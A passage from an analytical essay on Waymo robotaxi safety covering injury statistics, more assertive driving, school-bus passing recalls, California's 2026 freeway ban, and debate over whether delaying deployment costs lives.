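Insurance claims offer a partial check, because they don't depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. But claims depend on who was at fault, and Waymo took part in the study.

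Critics mostly object to what the data leave out. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Safety advocates cited in Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* call the data incomplete. But Waymo publishes its crash list, mileage and benchmarks, so outsiders can redo the calculation, and much of the research behind it has passed peer review.

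Robotaxis also add empty miles between passengers. If a robotaxi drove 1.7 miles for every private-car mile it replaced (a hypothetical ratio), injury crashes would still fall by about 70%.

### More assertive driving

In 2025 Waymo made its cars drive more assertively. In November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive", after years in which they had tended to let others go first. An assertive car moves off sooner at a four-way stop, changes lanes more readily and accepts smaller gaps in traffic. Waymo's reason is that an overcautious car blocks traffic and can cause crashes, for instance when the driver behind doesn't expect it to stop.

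Small changes of this kind make a big difference to traffic. If oncoming cars arrive at random at a rate of $q$ per second, a car that needs a gap of $t$ seconds to turn across them waits on average

$$\frac{e^{qt}-1}{q} - t$$

seconds. With one oncoming car every 5 seconds, a car that insists on an 8-second gap waits about 12 seconds, while a car that accepts 6 seconds waits less than 6.

The passenger and everyone queuing behind wait less, and Waymo can earn more fares per car because trips are quicker. The oncoming driver or cyclist loses two seconds of margin, which they would need if the software had misjudged their speed. They get nothing in return that time, though they benefit on other days when they are waiting behind a robotaxi.

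The company's claim that caution causes crashes is harder to support than its argument about blocked traffic. Waymo counts vehicles, and a typical front-to-rear crash involves one that hits and one that is hit, so human drivers would be in the front vehicle in about 85 of the 169 such crashes expected of them. Waymo had 88 altogether. Even if the Waymo car was hit from behind in every one, that is about as often as human drivers would be. Hesitant driving therefore doesn't seem to have caused many extra injury crashes.

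Waymo's totals combine miles from before and after the change, so they can't isolate its effect, but earlier totals help a little. Hawkins reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at 170 million miles, compared with 95% at 271 million. Both percentages correspond to about three crashes, which suggests that few or none happened in the last 100 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 20. Some police reports may still be missing, but if assertive driving had made serious crashes much more common, the totals should show some sign of it by now.

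### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature that kept the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses, and to an August 2025 update that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. Cruise's rule about pulling over had similarly put courtesy ahead of someone's safety. There is no public evidence that the shift to assertive driving caused the school-bus incidents, though both that shift and the August update affected how the cars balance waiting against moving.

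The main events were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an inquiry after a video from Atlanta |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
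| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the fix worked |

Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo's recall report lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

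The January case shows that new software could not solve the whole problem, because Waymo had let a single mistaken answer from a remote assistant in another state override the car's correct stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent the assistant, in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

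NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The fix therefore didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the fix and the second inquiry. If the agency counted incidents over that whole period and the weekly rate stayed the same, about 80% would have come after the fix, or more if the rate rose with the size of the fleet. "Most" could mean 55%, which would suggest a real improvement, or 90%, which would suggest none. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency has withheld the total. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, though a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

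### Service during school hours

The Robot Report wrote that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were loading and unloading, after at least five incidents that followed the company's assurance of a fix. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to. According to techyes.pages.dev's *Waymo school buses probe*, the district told Reuters that Waymo had refused and that another Waymo car had passed a loading bus on 1 December.

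When Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, announced the recall, he acknowledged that "our behavior should be better". He also said that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This suggests the best defence of continuing service, which is that without robotaxis, passengers would still have gone by car, with a driver more likely to hurt someone. The five other vehicles in January are a concrete reason to worry about that.

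By Waymo's own figures, however, a pause would have made the roads only slightly less safe. If its Austin cars drove 400,000 miles a week, 15% of them during the hours in question (both figures are invented), a pause would shift 60,000 miles a week to human drivers. Human drivers in Austin have 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so this would cause about one extra serious crash every 100 school weeks. The pause would also have kept the cars away from loading buses while Waymo checked its fix. Alternatively, Waymo could have kept serving Austin but routed its cars around streets where buses stop.

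Waymo had a financial incentive to continue. Even at an assumed $1,000 each, 12 citations would cost only $12,000, and a near miss with a child leads to no insurance claim, while mornings and afternoons are busy times for a taxi company. Waymo knew of the danger, had received a specific request to remove it, and kept driving. That comes close to crowding out, though Waymo's internal reasons are not public, and it may have believed that its fix was good enough and that its cars were still safer than the alternative.

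NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in January 2026, after Waymo reported that one of its cars had struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

### Closed freeway lanes

California's freeway ban of November 2026 followed the same pattern of fault, correction and recurrence. Most people learned of the ban six days after it took effect, from reports such as the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026).

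Earlier in the year, Waymo had recalled its software because, according to NHTSA, it could let a car enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed". Waymo kept its cars off freeways until late July, but the incursion near Burlingame followed in November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV's order cites "recurring incursions" despite the corrective actions and restrictions already in place. The order also cites an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to get past highway patrol officers who were holding traffic back.

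MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order changes Waymo's permits for paid rides and for driverless testing. Waymo therefore can't test a fix on California's freeways without a human driver. The restriction will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Waymo replied that it was working with the state to resume freeway rides. It also paused them outside California, which the order did not require. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo filed two more recalls two days after the news broke, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. It was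 still developing a remedy for the closed-lane recall.

Waymo notes that nobody was hurt near Burlingame, but this is weak evidence of safety. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports 11 entries into closed lanes. Even if none of the 11 led to a collision, the chance that the next one does could statistically be as high as 24%. Waymo can't use its impressive averages to answer the DMV either, because they exclude freeways and don't list road workers as a group.

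California's response was narrower than its response to Cruise, which lost all its driverless permits. Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is good. The state had updated its rules in April to strengthen enforcement (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Regulators have less reason to hesitate if they can remove one kind of road from a permit than if their only option is to shut a company down.

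### Driving in Tokyo and London

Waymo began work in Tokyo in 2025 with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu, whose drivers drove Waymo's cars manually to gather data. Waymo also plans its first European services in London and Munich. In Tokyo and London, the cars must drive on the left and may not turn at a red light, which is often allowed in the United States.

In the United States, Japan and Britain, the danger around a stopped school bus is that a child will step out from behind it, but drivers' duties differ. American drivers must generally stop, while Japanese drivers must slow down and check that it is safe. Britain has no general rule about stopped school buses, although its Highway Code warns drivers to look out for children. A self-driving car that stopped for every school bus in London would therefore confuse the drivers behind it. If it followed British practice in Austin, it would break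 the law.

Driving depends on local custom as well as law. On many London streets, parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, so two drivers who meet have to settle who gives way, often by flashing their headlights. Many side streets in Tokyo have no pavement, and a car that kept the same distance from pedestrians as on a wide road in Phoenix might never get through. It could make up for passing closer by driving more slowly, which would make any crash less severe.

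Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit and requires passengers to wear seat belts everywhere, whatever local drivers do. It also reviews its software against set safety criteria before releasing it. But the company doesn't publish how much weight its software gives to pedestrian risk and traffic flow, so outsiders can't tell whether it accepts more risk to a pedestrian in Tokyo than to one in Phoenix to keep traffic moving. The eight-country study found that people across countries want everyday risk shared in much the same way, which is a reason to keep the sharing of risk fixed and adapt only driving manners.

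Assertiveness falls between the two. Pulling into a gap that is normal in San Francisco may seem rude in Tokyo, and drivers who don't expect a car to pull out may react too late. A company could reasonably set assertiveness city by city, as long as it lowers the safety margin only where local drivers expect the move.

### Does delay cost lives?

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in July 2026 that delaying self-driving cars leads to more deaths. Waymo makes a similar argument, citing a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

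Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, and the company's mileage totals imply about four million a week by spring 2026. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers holds, its cars avoid a serious-injury crash about every nine days, so stopping the whole fleet for a year would lead to roughly 40 more such crashes. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, five times its current fleet. A fleet that size would avoid five times as many serious-injury crashes if the new miles were equally safe.

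Growth would also multiply the rare faults. If the cars keep passing school buses or entering closed lanes at the same rate per mile, a fleet five times the size will do so five times as often. Waymo would have to cut that rate by 80% just to keep the number of incidents constant. In both cases described here, its first correction wasn't enough.

The reply to Slotkin is that average safety doesn't show who bears the remaining risk or whether they agreed to it. This reply is weak for most pedestrians, since Waymo's cars injure far fewer of them than human drivers do. It is much stronger for road workers behind cones, because no published figure shows that Waymo's cars make them safer, and they can't avoid the cars without leaving their jobs.

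The harm from delay also depends on which miles it affects. Taking every Waymo car off the road would probably lead to injuries. Keeping the cars off freeways until they can recognise a closure may also lead to injuries, because some passengers will ride with human drivers instead, but nobody can say how many without freeway crash rates. Waymo says it will publish those rates once it has driven enough freeway miles, but collecting the data exposes other people on the road to the risk being measured.
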